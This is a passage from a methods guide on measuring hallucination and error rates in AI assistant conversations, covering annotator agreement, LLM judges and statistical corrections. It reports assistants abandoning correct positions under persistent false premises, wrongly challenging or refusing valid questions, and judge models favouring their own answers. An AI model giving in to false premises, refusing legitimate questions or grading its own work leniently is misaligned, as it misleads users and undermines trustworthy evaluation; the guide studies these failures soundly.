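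VISTA's labels also correspond only loosely to distorted and invented claims. "Library membership is free" leaves out the residence condition, but the leaflet doesn't explicitly refute the claim, so VISTA might well label it as lacking evidence.

The students agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.832, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They disagreed with the datasets' original labels on 60 of the 227 turns (26.4%). In 34 of these, they found an unsupported or contradicted claim that the original annotators had missed. Another 18 were mainly opinions or expressions of uncertainty that the datasets had marked as verifiable. The datasets had marked six others as unverifiable, and these looked that way alone but made sense with the earlier conversation. The other two contained garbled text.

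Lewis and colleagues also tested VISTA with parts removed. With the model DeepSeek-V3, the full method classified 81.7% of FaithDial turns correctly. Accuracy fell to 77.2% when the splitting step was not given the earlier conversation, but stayed at 81.7% without the store, probably because most FaithDial turns depend only on their own document.

### Contradictions between turns

When an assistant contradicts itself, it is better to label both claims against the reference and record the contradiction separately than to always count the later claim as the error. If the assistant first gives the opening days as Tuesday to Sunday and later as Tuesday to Saturday, and the leaflet confirms the later claim, counting that claim as the error would penalize a true statement. Labelling the claims separately also works when the reference doesn't show which one is true. If the assistant first says the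 building won an architecture prize and later denies that it ever won one, the leaflet supports neither claim, but they can't both be true.

VISTA could miss that conflict because its store wouldn't contain an unsupported claim about a prize. The standard version also did badly on a test with 250 contradictory dialogues and 250 consistent ones. Lewis and colleagues report F1, a score out of 100 that is high only if a method finds most of the contradictions and raises few false alarms. With GPT-5, the standard version scored 24.9, while a version that could also see the full conversation when checking and sorting claims scored 86.1.

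The conversation helps in detecting contradictions because some claims conflict only in context. "The assistant's brother lives out of town" and "The assistant's brother lives in the city" could describe two brothers, unless the conversation makes clear that there is only one. However, *I like fish, especially dolphins* (Nie, Williamson et al., 2020) found that comparing individual utterances was more robust than giving a model the conversation as one block of text, though language models have improved greatly since then.

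The store mattered more in this test, at least for weaker models. Removing it lowered DeepSeek's score from 72.7 to 50.0, but GPT-5's only from 86.1 to 85.1. GPT-5 did better, at 89.1, when it judged the dialogue in a single prompt without splitting it into claims. With a strong model, it may therefore be simplest to look for contradictions in the whole conversation and count claims separately.

False alarms are a bigger problem in real conversations, where contradictions are rarer than in the test. When given the full conversation, GPT-5 wrongly flagged about 14% of the consistent dialogues. If 5% of dialogues contained a contradiction, about three quarters of its flags would be wrong. In the human study, the students agreed with only 6 of the 28 "contradicted" labels GPT-5 gave to claims.

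### False premises from the user

The visitor's question about Sunday contained a false premise, but it came from the assistant. A visitor can also bring one along. Suppose someone who has only just arrived asks, "What time do you open on Sundays?" The assistant could reply in three ways:

- "The library opens at 9 on Sundays."
- "The library opens at 9."
- "The library is closed on Sundays."

The first reply is an error under any rule, and the last is a proper correction. The middle reply contains only a true claim, but the visitor will probably still come on a Sunday.

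*SPINE* would not count this reply as giving in, but it separately records whether each reply contains the correction, so the omission would show up. An earlier test, SYCON-Bench, uses a yes-or-no rule that *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) reproduces. A reply passes if it challenges the premise, even implicitly, and fails if it continues as if the premise were true. "The library opens at 9" would probably fail. In a claim count, it seems best to label the claim as conveyed and flag the misleading omission.

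It also helps to distinguish an assistant that never had the right answer from one that gave it up. In SPINE, a second model plays a mistaken user who keeps arguing for up to 25 turns. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra failed to state the correct position at the start for only 2 of 100 false premises, but had failed on 25 by the fifth turn and 65 by the last. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 6, 51 and 97. A count based on short conversations would miss many of these errors. SPINE stops each conversation at the first failure, so it can't show whether the model would have corrected itself later.

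Averages can hide this kind of change. *FPCO-Dialog* (2026), a test for models that handle images and text, tracked how often each model corrected false premises. The gaps between models stayed fairly stable in the running average, but turn-by-turn results showed that some models kept correcting at a steady rate while others did so noticeably less often after the first false premise. When a user repeats a false premise, it therefore makes sense to report each turn as well as the total.

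An assistant can also be too suspicious of a valid question. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) gives the lowest mark to answers that wrongly challenge such a question or refuse to answer it. If a visitor asks about a library's Saturday hours and the assistant wrongly replies that the library is closed on Saturdays, that counts as a distorted claim. If the assistant only replies, "Are you sure we're open then?", there may be no claim to count, so the checker should record the unjustified challenge separately.

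## Having people label the claims

One person could label the seven claims about the library in a few minutes, but with only one set of labels, nobody could tell how many were wrong. Researchers therefore usually have two or more people label at least some of the same claims separately, and measure how often they agree.

### From guideline to final label

There is no standard protocol, but this one combines the practices of several careful studies:

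1. Write a guideline that defines each label and includes rules for borderline cases such as rounding.
2. Give all the annotators the same practice claims and ask for a written reason for every label.
3. Revise the guideline wherever the reasons show that people understood it differently.
4. Have at least two annotators label the real claims without seeing each other's work, and record the evidence for each label.
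5. Measure agreement.
6. Settle the disagreements, and mark a claim "ambiguous" if two labels are still defensible.
7. Have someone else check a sample of the final labels.

Rashkin and colleagues followed most of these steps. They started with a pilot of 50 to 100 items, used the annotators' written reasons to find common misunderstandings, and changed the guideline to address them. The annotators also collected cases they found hard to judge. The researchers ruled on these and added the recurring ones to the guideline.

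For a conveyed or distorted claim, the evidence is the relevant line of the leaflet. An invented claim has no such line, so the annotator should note where they looked. For *FaithBench*, a collection of AI-written summaries with the errors marked, Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) built a tool that helps with this search by highlighting the source sentences closest in meaning to whatever the annotator has selected. Annotators can also use AI to check facts, but *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) allows this only as support, never as the sole basis for a label.

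When errors are rare, annotators may stop looking for them. To counter this, Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan (2023), in *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text*, planted 355 simple errors, such as a wrong player's name, in 40 basketball reports written by people. At least two of the three annotators found 94% of them. Planted errors also show how often all the annotators miss the same mistake, which can't be measured from their agreement.

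To settle disagreements, Thomson and colleagues had a curator keep the errors that most of the annotators had marked. Bao and colleagues had the annotators discuss their disagreements, but encouraged them to keep their labels if they were confident. Agreement in the first round was sometimes no better than chance, and it rose considerably after the discussions. The agreement from before discussion is the best figure to publish, since the later figure partly measures how persuasive the annotators were.

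### Disagreement over which claims there are

Suppose annotator A lists the usual seven claims from the library dialogue. Annotator B writes "The library is open Tuesday to Sunday, 9 to 5" as one claim and so lists six. Five claims appear on both lists. A common measure of overlap is F1, which is twice the number of shared claims divided by the combined length of the lists:

F1 = (2 × 5) / (7 + 6) = 77%

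A and B can now compare labels for only the five shared claims. This leaves out the error about Sunday, although both would have caught it. It is therefore simpler to agree on one list before labeling starts, and to report the overlap between the original lists separately.

Annotators who highlight errors in the text can also disagree about where an error starts and ends. If one highlights "Sunday" and another highlights "Tuesday to Sunday", they have found the same mistake, but their character-level F1 is only 52%. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of Arabic answers with marked errors, reports 88% on this measure.

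### Disagreement over the labels

Once two annotators have the same list, the obvious measure is the percentage of claims they label alike. This can be misleading when errors are rare, because two people who call almost everything correct will agree on most claims by luck. *Cohen's kappa* adjusts for luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of claims on which the annotators agree. p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they really did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

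For example, suppose A and B label 100 claims from a fairly accurate assistant:

| | B: correct | B: error |
|---|---|---|
| **A: correct** | 90 | 4 |
| **A: error** | 4 | 2 |

Two people label the same 100 claims and agree on 92 of them. Each calls 94 claims correct and 6 wrong, so they would be expected to agree by chance on a proportion of 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.887. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) = 0.29. If each had called half the claims wrong, the same 92% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84.

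Published figures show the same effect. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* reports agreement on 271 of 300 answers (90.3%), slightly lower than in the example, but a kappa of 0.808, which implies that chance agreement was only about 50%. *Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains* (2024) attributes its low kappas mainly to the rarity of errors.

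Some researchers see this as a flaw in kappa and use another measure. *Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages* (2021), for instance, adds Randolph's kappa, which ignores how common each label is. With two labels, it always sets chance agreement at 50%, so A and B would score 0.84. That seems too generous for error counting, because only two of the ten claims flagged by either A or B were flagged by both. Publishing the whole table lets readers see how little the flags overlapped.

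*Krippendorff's alpha* compares disagreements instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the disagreement observed and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. For the table above, alpha is also 0.29. Alpha works with any number of annotators, even if some skip items. It can also treat some disagreements as smaller than others, so a researcher could count "distorted" against "invented" as half a disagreement.

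Alpha is just as sensitive to rare labels. In Rashkin and colleagues' study, pairs of annotators agreed on whether replies were understandable 96% of the time in one set of conversations and 93% of the time in another, but the alphas were 0.91 and 0.60. Nearly all replies in the second set were understandable, which probably explains most of the difference in alpha.

### Dividing the errors into types

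Agreement usually falls when annotators have to say what kind of error they have found. Suppose B accepts "Library membership is free" as conveyed, and calls the Sunday opening invented because the leaflet doesn't mention Sundays. If A and B only judge whether each claim is an error, they agree on six of the seven claims, and kappa is 0.70. With three labels, they agree on five, and kappa is 0.48. Seven claims are far too few for a real estimate, but larger studies show the same pattern.

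| Dataset | Labels compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| HalluTruthQA-4K | error or no error | κ = 0.92 |
| HalluTruthQA-4K | broad type of error | κ = 0.86 |
| HalluTruthQA-4K | fine type of error | κ = 0.80 |
| FaithBench | consistent, unwanted | α = 0.749 |
| FaithBench | consistent, benign, unwanted | α = 0.679 |
| FaithBench | consistent or benign, questionable, unwanted | α = 0.582 |

In FaithBench, a "benign" hallucination is missing from the source but true or reasonable enough for a reader to accept, and a "questionable" one is a case where people may disagree about whether it is a hallucination. FaithBench's agreement figures are probably lower than they would be for ordinary summaries, because Bao and colleagues picked texts on which automatic detectors had disagreed. HalluTruthQA-4K's figures are probably somewhat high, because they compare experts with reviewers who were checking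 the experts' work.

Neither dataset separates distorted claims from invented ones. *VeriFact* comes closer, because three clinicians compared each statement about a patient with the hospital's notes and chose "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Not Addressed". For claims from AI-written summaries, they agreed 88.5% of the time, but only 34.0% of the time where at least one had chosen "Not Supported". Some of that drop is automatic, because this group leaves out every claim that all three called supported. But 34% is roughly what we would see if one of the three disagreed with the other two on every claim, so they can rarely have been unanimous that the notes failed to support a claim.

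Dialogue can be even harder to label. Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Groundedness in Dialogue Systems*, sorted replies from early chatbots into five categories: supported, contradicted, hallucinated, off-topic and generic. Annotators answered a series of questions rather than picking a category directly, such as whether a sentence was about the same topic as the source and whether the source fully supported it. The average alpha was about 0.41. One reason it was not higher was that a disagreement over an early question carried over into the later ones. The categories also overlapped, since a reply can easily be both off-topic and hallucinated.

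(VISTA's students agreed much more closely, but contradicted claims were so rare that they seldom had to draw the hardest distinction.)

Annotators often confuse the labels when a claim is partly right. In *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (2024), annotators agreed most when the evidence fully supported an answer. They often confused partial support with irrelevance, and relied on shared keywords when they didn't know the subject. A count should therefore give the total number of errors first and treat the split between distorted and invented claims as less certain.

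### Claims that interpret a conversation

Some claims have no matching line in the reference. For example, if the library's manager asks an AI to summarise the day's conversations, it might report that a visitor was frustrated about the Sunday closure even though the visitor never used the word "frustrated".

*FECT* (Shin, Matharu and colleagues, 2025) studied claims that interpret customer service calls and chats. Two annotators working without a guideline had a kappa of only 0.28, because they had different ideas of what "factual" meant for an interpretation. The researchers then wrote a guideline in which they instructed annotators to *decompose* a claim into its smallest meaningful parts, *decouple* the concrete words from the interpretive ones, and *detach* the relation between the parts from the parts themselves.

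In practice, this takes four steps. For the claim "The customer chose the plan for specific dentist coverage", they are:

1. Find explicit mentions of the concrete things, such as the plan and the dentist coverage.
2. Find explicit or implied evidence for the descriptive word "specific".
3. Find evidence for words about feelings, preferences or the behaviour that reflects them, such as "chose".
4. Check the relation, which here means whether the dentist coverage was the reason for the choice.

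The claim is factual only if it passes every step. Here, the customer mentions a specific dentist they want to use and then asks to make the change, which is enough to imply the reason.

With the guideline, kappa rose to 0.58. The annotators then discussed their disagreements and found that many depended on assumptions they couldn't check against the conversation. For example, when one customer was "concerned" about a card that hadn't arrived, some annotators thought this showed frustration and others didn't. Kappa reached 0.82 after Shin and colleagues left out the ambiguous claims, 31 about feelings and 53 about relations, and kept the other 410.

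The guideline seems to have helped a lot, although some of the first increase may have come from practice. The second increase came from leaving out the claims people disagreed about, which is bound to raise agreement. Leaving them out is reasonable for a benchmark, which needs right answers, but it would be a mistake in an error count. If an assistant often reads too much into conversations, the count would omit many of its most doubtful claims.

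FECT labels claims only as factual or non-factual, but recording the step at which a claim fails could help sort the errors. If the conversation never mentions a dentist, the claim is probably invented. If it mentions the dentist and the plan but doesn't connect them, the claim is distorted.

### Marking errors without listing claims

Thomson and colleagues skip the list of claims altogether. Their annotators read a computer-written report of a basketball game, about 300 words long, and highlight each error. They check the report against the world, mostly using a statistics website, and put every error into one of six categories:

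- **Name:** a wrong person, place, organisation or day of the week.
- **Number:** a wrong figure, in digits or words.
- **Word:** any other incorrect word or phrase.
- **Context:** something literally true that leads the reader to a false conclusion.
- **Not checkable:** a statement that nobody can check in a reasonable time.
- **Other:** anything else, such as nonsense.

The context category is useful for misleading omissions. One report listed the Grizzlies' scorers and then mentioned that Isaiah Thomas "added 15 points", which he did, but for the other team. In the library dialogue, an annotator would probably highlight "Sunday" as a name error and "free" as a context error. The annotator would mark the prize as a word error if they could show that the building never won one, and as not checkable otherwise.

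Annotators can agree well on these categories. *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (2020), which introduced the method, reports a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) of 0.79 for error type.

It can be hard to decide how many errors a faulty passage contains. For example, the sentence "Lou Williams scored 30 points and had six rebounds" gives Solomon Hill's figures. An annotator could mark both numbers as wrong, or only the name. Thomson and colleagues tell annotators to choose the reading with the fewest errors, so this sentence counts as one error.

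The rule is sometimes hard to apply. Another sentence mixed up two players' statistics so badly that annotators disagreed about which player it described, and one marked seven errors while another marked nine. Seven was correct under the rule, but the nine marks required changing fewer characters. Annotators can't be expected to try every possible correction, and some sentences were so nonsensical that they struggled to mark individual errors.

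The main drawback of direct marking is that it doesn't count correct claims. In the library dialogue, it gives three errors in 36 words, or 8.3 per 100 words. If the assistant had added 36 words of greetings and good wishes, that rate would have halved, but the error rate per claim would have stayed at 3 in 7. Direct marking works well for finding what goes wrong in texts of similar length and content, but conversations vary too much for it to compare assistants fairly.

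### Expertise, time and cost

The time needed depends heavily on how much the annotator has to read. Rashkin and colleagues' annotators usually checked a single passage. They averaged 375 seconds per conversational reply in the pilot, when they had to write down their reasons, and 73 seconds by the end. *VeriFact*'s 25 clinicians had to search a patient's hospital notes, and spent 1,618 hours on 13,290 statements, or nearly two and a half minutes per judgement. HalluHard's annotators had to check cited sources on the web, and needed about ten hours for around 120 claims.

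Two people working at the clinicians' speed would need about 81 hours between them to label 1,000 claims. Thomson and colleagues put the cost of their method at 30 US dollars per 300-word report with three annotators. In *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics* (2024), a team of ten checked 274 AI answers for 25 hours at 49 dollars an hour, a total of 1,225 dollars. They agreed more on omissions (an alpha of 0.73) than on hallucinations (0.60), perhaps because they had a list of the arguments each answer was supposed to cover.

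Trained annotators can agree with each other and still label replies differently from experts. Rashkin and colleagues compared their trained annotators with two of the researchers on 50 conversational replies. On whether the source supported a reply, the annotators' alpha among themselves was 0.76 across the full set, but their alpha with the experts was 0.54. The experts tended to be stricter, and rejected a reply about John Mayer that the annotators accepted, because the source referred only to "mayer". High agreement can therefore mean that annotators are lenient in the same way, and having an expert relabel a small sample is a good way to check.

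### Is disagreement noise or ambiguity?

Some disagreements arise because an annotator misses an error. When two annotators in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021) agreed on the type of an error, the third often saw no error. Annotators were especially likely to miss pronouns that didn't refer to anyone in the summary, even though the instructions described this problem.

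Thomson and colleagues found something similar with basketball reports. Each of their annotators found only 82% to 87% of the verified errors, but any two together found at least 95%. (These figures are somewhat inflated, because the same three people produced the list of errors.) The researchers then showed 796 of the errors to four people and asked whether others might disagree that they were errors. For 88% of the errors, all four said no. People agree very well when there isn't much to interpret. *Halluscoring 2026* (2026) similarly reports kappas of 0.94 to 0.98 when annotators compared answers with verified ones.

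But more careful reading wouldn't settle the case of FECT's concerned customer. A practical test is to show each annotator the other's evidence. If one says, "I missed that", the disagreement was noise. If both understand the evidence and still disagree, the claim is ambiguous. Rashkin and colleagues' experts marked such cases "either option acceptable".

Ambiguous claims should stay in the count under their own label, because how they're handled can change the result considerably. In FaithBench, 40% of the summaries by GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had an unwanted hallucination, and including questionable ones raised this to 53%. In the library dialogue, suppose A and B still can't agree about free membership, because B thinks anyone asking how to join probably lives in the town. The dialogue then has two definite errors and one ambiguous claim, so its error rate is between 29% and 43%.

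## Having a model label the claims, and correcting for its mistakes

Labelling 1,000 claims by hand can take several days. A language model used as a *judge* can do it in minutes for a few dollars, but it also makes mistakes, and these affect the error rate measured for the assistant it is checking.

A judge model can split the reply into claims, find the relevant parts of the reference, and label each claim. The library leaflet is short enough to give the judge in full. When the reference runs to hundreds of pages, a search program usually picks out a few passages, and the judge gets only those.

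### How mistakes spread between stages

A mistake at one stage of labeling often looks like the assistant's mistake at the next stage, or hides a mistake the assistant did make. The table shows how this could happen with the library dialogue.

| Stage | Mistake | Effect on the count |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | shortens "Late books cost 10 pence a day" to "Books cost 10 pence a day" | a conveyed claim counts as distorted |
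| Splitting | expands "membership is free" to "membership is free for town residents" | a distorted claim counts as conveyed |
| Retrieving | misses the line about Ada Brook | a conveyed claim counts as invented |
| Labelling | accepts "Tuesday to Sunday" because it resembles "Tuesday to Saturday" | a distorted claim counts as conveyed |

In the first three rows, the labelling model could do its own job perfectly and still give the wrong label.

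Splitting mistakes seem fairly harmless in long answers. *VetScore* (2026), a method for checking answers about animal health, includes a manual check of 120 text segments. Eleven had problems, most often a slight change of meaning, but correcting them barely changed the average score. To keep the splitter from silently correcting claims, some developers have it copy them word for word, as *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) does. In conversation, though, copying leaves it unclear what words like "it" refer to. Splitters can also leave a long statement whole. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes unsplit claims that passed on evidence that supported only part of them.

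Retrieval can do more damage. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) gave documents in chunks of about 500 words to a checker that could read long documents. Among claims whose words were spread over several chunks, the verdict changed from supported to unsupported for more than 10% in 8 of 11 datasets, while fewer than 5% changed the other way.

It helps to record "no evidence found" separately from "invented", because a model can miss evidence that exists. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026), GPT-6 Astra used web access to reassess 198 records that a limited search had left unverifiable. Human reviewers then checked 20 selected labels and changed 6, partly because they found evidence that the model hadn't.

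### The cardiology audit

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) report the most detailed recent test of a judge. They wrote 160 questions about four European heart-disease guidelines, and a practising doctor approved them all. GPT-5.4 answered the questions from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, split the answers into claims and labelled each one supported, refuted or unverifiable by comparing it with five retrieved guideline passages. GPT-5.4 then rewrote any refuted claims.

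The researchers tried four ways of dividing up and searching the guidelines, and ran each three times. On the first pass, each set-up flagged between 141 and 157 claims as refuted, making 606 flags in total. They then audited every flag, and the doctor confirmed the ones they thought were real errors.

| Audit result | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The claim contradicts the guideline | 284 | 46.9% |
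| The claim agrees with the guideline, so the judge was wrong | 235 | 38.8% |
| The claim is correct according to another source | 50 | 8.3% |
| The claim follows a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6.1% |

Only 50.6% of flags were true hallucinations in the best set-up, and 44.7% in the worst. If the count instead measures faithfulness to the supplied guideline, the last two rows are also errors, and 61% of the flags were right. The other 39% were the judge's own mistakes.

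The doctor also reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the judge's labels and found five errors. The sample deliberately included all 11 claims that a second judge had disputed, so Masimov and colleagues weighted the results to match the 300 claims it came from:

(289/300 × 2/89) + (11/300 × 3/11) = 3.2%

The judge had accepted 14,274 claims. If 3.2% of those were wrong, it missed about 452 errors, more than the 284 it caught. It would then have caught only 39% of all errors, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 75% because the doctor found so few. The judge flagged 606 claims, not far from the estimated 736 errors, because its false alarms partly offset its misses. Most of the claims it flagged were actually correct.

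The judge's misses also affect the study's headline result, that only 1.7% of final answers contained genuine errors. That figure counts only errors the judge still flagged at the end, so the real share is probably much higher.

False alarms did further harm when GPT-5.4 tried to fix claims that were already right. The rewriting introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors still flagged in the final answers.

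GPT-5.4, used as a second judge and given the same passages, confirmed 82% of the true hallucinations but also 48% of the first judge's false alarms. Agreement between two models is therefore weak evidence that they are right, especially when both come from the same company.

### Other tests of checkers

Godbole and Jia compared five checkers, all from 2024 or earlier, on 11 collections of human-labelled claims. Two of them, GPT-4-turbo and the small open model Bespoke-7B, had nearly the same average accuracy. But on 5 of 14 sets of claims (one collection was divided into four), fewer than half of the claims that either model flagged were flagged by both.

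Checkers with similar accuracy can also err in opposite directions. On summaries of media interviews, GPT-4-turbo underestimated the error rate by about 12 percentage points, while another checker with the same accuracy overestimated it by about 11. A single agreement figure, like those for HalluHard's judge, doesn't show the direction of such a bias.

The checkers relied heavily on shared wording. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims that closely resembled the source. This is a serious weakness when counting distorted claims, which tend to reuse most of the reference's words. Current models are much stronger, but the cardiology errors were also mostly of this type, such as a threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170.

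Judges are worse at naming the type of error than at detecting one. In an audit of 120 examples in *HIVE* (2026), automatic labels were right 92.5% of the time about whether an answer was correct, but only 78.3% of the time about the type of hallucination.

### Do judges favour their own family?

There is good evidence that models often favor their own answers when judging. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 real questions from doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers with the names of the models that wrote them hidden. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges placed the same answer. The gap was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B. In simulated consultations with patients, the average gap was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places. Revealing the models' names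 reduced the bias slightly, so hiding them offers little protection.

Judges also favor answers from related models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four older families of open models and never let a judge assess its own output. Answers still received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from judges in other families. Much of this difference was associated with how predictable the text was to the judge, which suggests that familiar wording contributes to the preference.

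Ranking answers is a different task from labelling claims, though. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than other judges did, but gave them lower scores. The closest evidence for claim counting comes from *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026), in which judges gave yes-or-no verdicts on criteria that a program could check. On coding problems, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failures as those of unrelated models, even though 97% of its verdicts were right overall. On a test of following instructions, most of the twelve judges also tended to favour their own answers, but the effect was statistically significant for only two. A majority vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias without removing it.

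Some of the measured bias may come from uncertainty rather than favouritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that judges can appear to prefer their own answers when they are uncertain, and proposes a control in which another model's wrong answer replaces the judge's own. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found no strong family pattern among its judges. It is still sensible to use a judge from a different family than the assistants being compared, and to check its mistakes separately for each assistant.

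### Why false alarms dominate when errors are rare

Two numbers describe a judge's mistakes. *Sensitivity* is the share of erroneous claims that it flags, and *specificity* is the share of correct claims that it passes. Together they determine the flagged rate:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose a judge has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and an assistant gets 1% of its claims wrong. Of 10,000 claims, 100 are wrong, and the judge flags 80 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 correct claims, which is 495. The measured error rate is 575 in 10,000, or about 5.8%, and only about one in seven flagged claims is wrong.

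| True error rate | Flagged rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.8% | 14% |
| 5% | 8.8% | 46% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 64% |
| 20% | 20.0% | 80% |
| 40% | 35.0% | 91% |

This judge overstates the error rate when the true error rate is below 20% and understates it when the true rate is above 20%. It also makes improvements look smaller than they are. If a new version of the assistant halves its error rate from 2% to 1%, the share of claims the judge flags falls only from 6.5% to 5.8%.

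Having a second model recheck the flagged claims removes some false alarms. *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026), a test of AI-written research papers, does this for claims that the first model labels contradictory. But the second model isn't given the errors that the first one missed, so rechecking can't raise sensitivity and may lower it.

### Correcting the rate

Rearranging the equation gives the true rate:

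true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI judges. (They treat "correct" as the positive result, so their sensitivity is the specificity used here.)

Imagine that the library keeps its assistant's conversations until it has 1,000 claims, and the judge above flags 120 of them, or 12%. The corrected rate is:

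(0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75 = 9.3%

If the judge had flagged fewer than 5% of the claims, the formula would have given a negative result. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the formula to estimate how often reviewers' comments on scientific papers are similar, and sets negative results to zero. A negative result may be due to chance, but it can also mean that the specificity estimate is too low.

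The corrected rate needs an interval that allows for uncertainty about the judge as well as the sample. Write *p* for the flagged rate among *n* claims, θ for the corrected rate, *s* for sensitivity measured on *m*₁ known errors, and *c* for specificity measured on *m*₀ known correct claims. The approximate variance is:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · c(1 − c)/m₀ + θ² · s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

If the library's figures for the judge came from 50 errors and 200 correct claims, the 95% interval is 9.3% plus or minus 4.7 points. This calculation assumes that claims are independent, though claims from the same conversation often aren't. More than half of the variance comes from the specificity term, so checking more correct claims would narrow the interval most.

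Correcting a model's labels is worthwhile only if the result is more precise than an estimate from the human labels alone. Here, if people had labelled 250 claims chosen at random, the error rate estimated from their labels would have had a margin of about 3.6 points, narrower than the corrected estimate's. Lee and colleagues tested seven model judges on users' votes between chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat the human labels alone, although a judge was on an easier benchmark.

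### Correcting three labels

A judge can count the errors correctly but misreport how many are distorted and how many are invented. If it labeled the library's Sunday opening as invented instead of distorted, it would report one distorted claim and two invented ones instead of two distorted and one invented, but the total would still be three errors in seven claims.

To correct this, someone needs a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the judge gives each label to claims of each true type. In this example, the judge never confuses correct claims with errors, but it calls 30% of distorted claims invented:

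| Judge's label | Truly conveyed | Truly distorted | Truly invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conveyed | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Distorted | 0% | 70% | 5% |
| Invented | 0% | 30% | 95% |

Suppose 1,000 claims include 80 distorted and 40 invented ones. The judge will label 0.70 × 80 + 0.05 × 40 = 58 claims as distorted and 0.30 × 80 + 0.95 × 40 = 62 as invented. The total is still 120, but invented claims seem slightly more common than distorted ones, when they are really half as common.

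We can recover the true counts by solving the same equations in reverse. If *d* is the number of distorted claims and *i* the number of invented ones, then 0.70*d* + 0.05*i* = 58 and 0.30*d* + 0.95*i* = 62, which gives *d* = 80 and *i* = 40. In general, multiplying the judge's counts by the inverse of the matrix gives the corrected counts. The same calculation works when the judge also confuses correct claims with errors.

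Each column needs enough audited claims of its type. VISTA's human study had only eight contradicted claims, so relabelling one would move a percentage in that column by 12.5 points. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare categories before applying the correction. For a small count, that may mean correcting only the total and reporting the split between categories uncorrected, with a warning.

### Drawing the human-checked sample

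Auditing only the flagged claims shows how many flags are right but not how many errors the judge missed, so the sample has to include unflagged claims too. Since errors are rarer among those, it makes sense to sample the two groups at different rates and weight the results.

For example, the library could check 60 of its 120 flagged claims and 220 of its 880 unflagged ones. Each flagged claim it checks would then count as two, and each unflagged claim it checks would count as four.

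| Judge's label | Claims | Checked | Errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 60 | 37 | 74 |
| Not flagged | 880 | 220 | 5 | 20 |

The estimated error rate is 94 in 1,000, or 9.4%. The judge's sensitivity is 74/94 = 79%, and its specificity is 860/906 = 95%. Without the weights, sensitivity would be overestimated at 37/42 = 88%, because the audit checked a larger share of the flagged claims than of the unflagged ones.

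(This estimate doesn't need the Rogan–Gladen formula, which would give the same 9.4%. The formula is useful when the library wants to apply the judge's measured sensitivity and specificity to a later batch.)

A few precautions make the audit more reliable:

- Choose claims at random within each group, and include every assistant being compared.
- Hide the judge's label from the people checking.
- Give them the original reply and the whole reference, so that they can catch splitting and retrieval mistakes too.
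- Check some complete turns for claims that the splitter missed, since those will never appear in the list.
- Measure the judge on the same unit that the rate uses.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) tested a judge on AI agents that handle transactions in conversation, and found that the judge caught about 20% of the known failure patterns. That figure isn't suitable for correcting a rate per turn, because one pattern may affect many turns.

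Another correction multiplies the flagged rate by the share of flags that are right, then divides by sensitivity. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) uses it for 30 languages. The share of flags that are right depends on how common errors are, so this correction works if the audited text and the new text have similar error rates, but it can be far off if they don't. With the judge in the earlier table, an audit of text with 40% errors would find that 91% of flags were right. Using that 91% to correct the flagged rate of an assistant with 1% errors would give a corrected rate of 6.6%.

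### Combining a small human sample with many machine labels

*Prediction-powered inference* starts from the human labels and uses the machine's labels to make the estimate more precise. In a version called PPI++, which Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, describes, the formula is:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (machine rate in all claims − machine rate in the sample)

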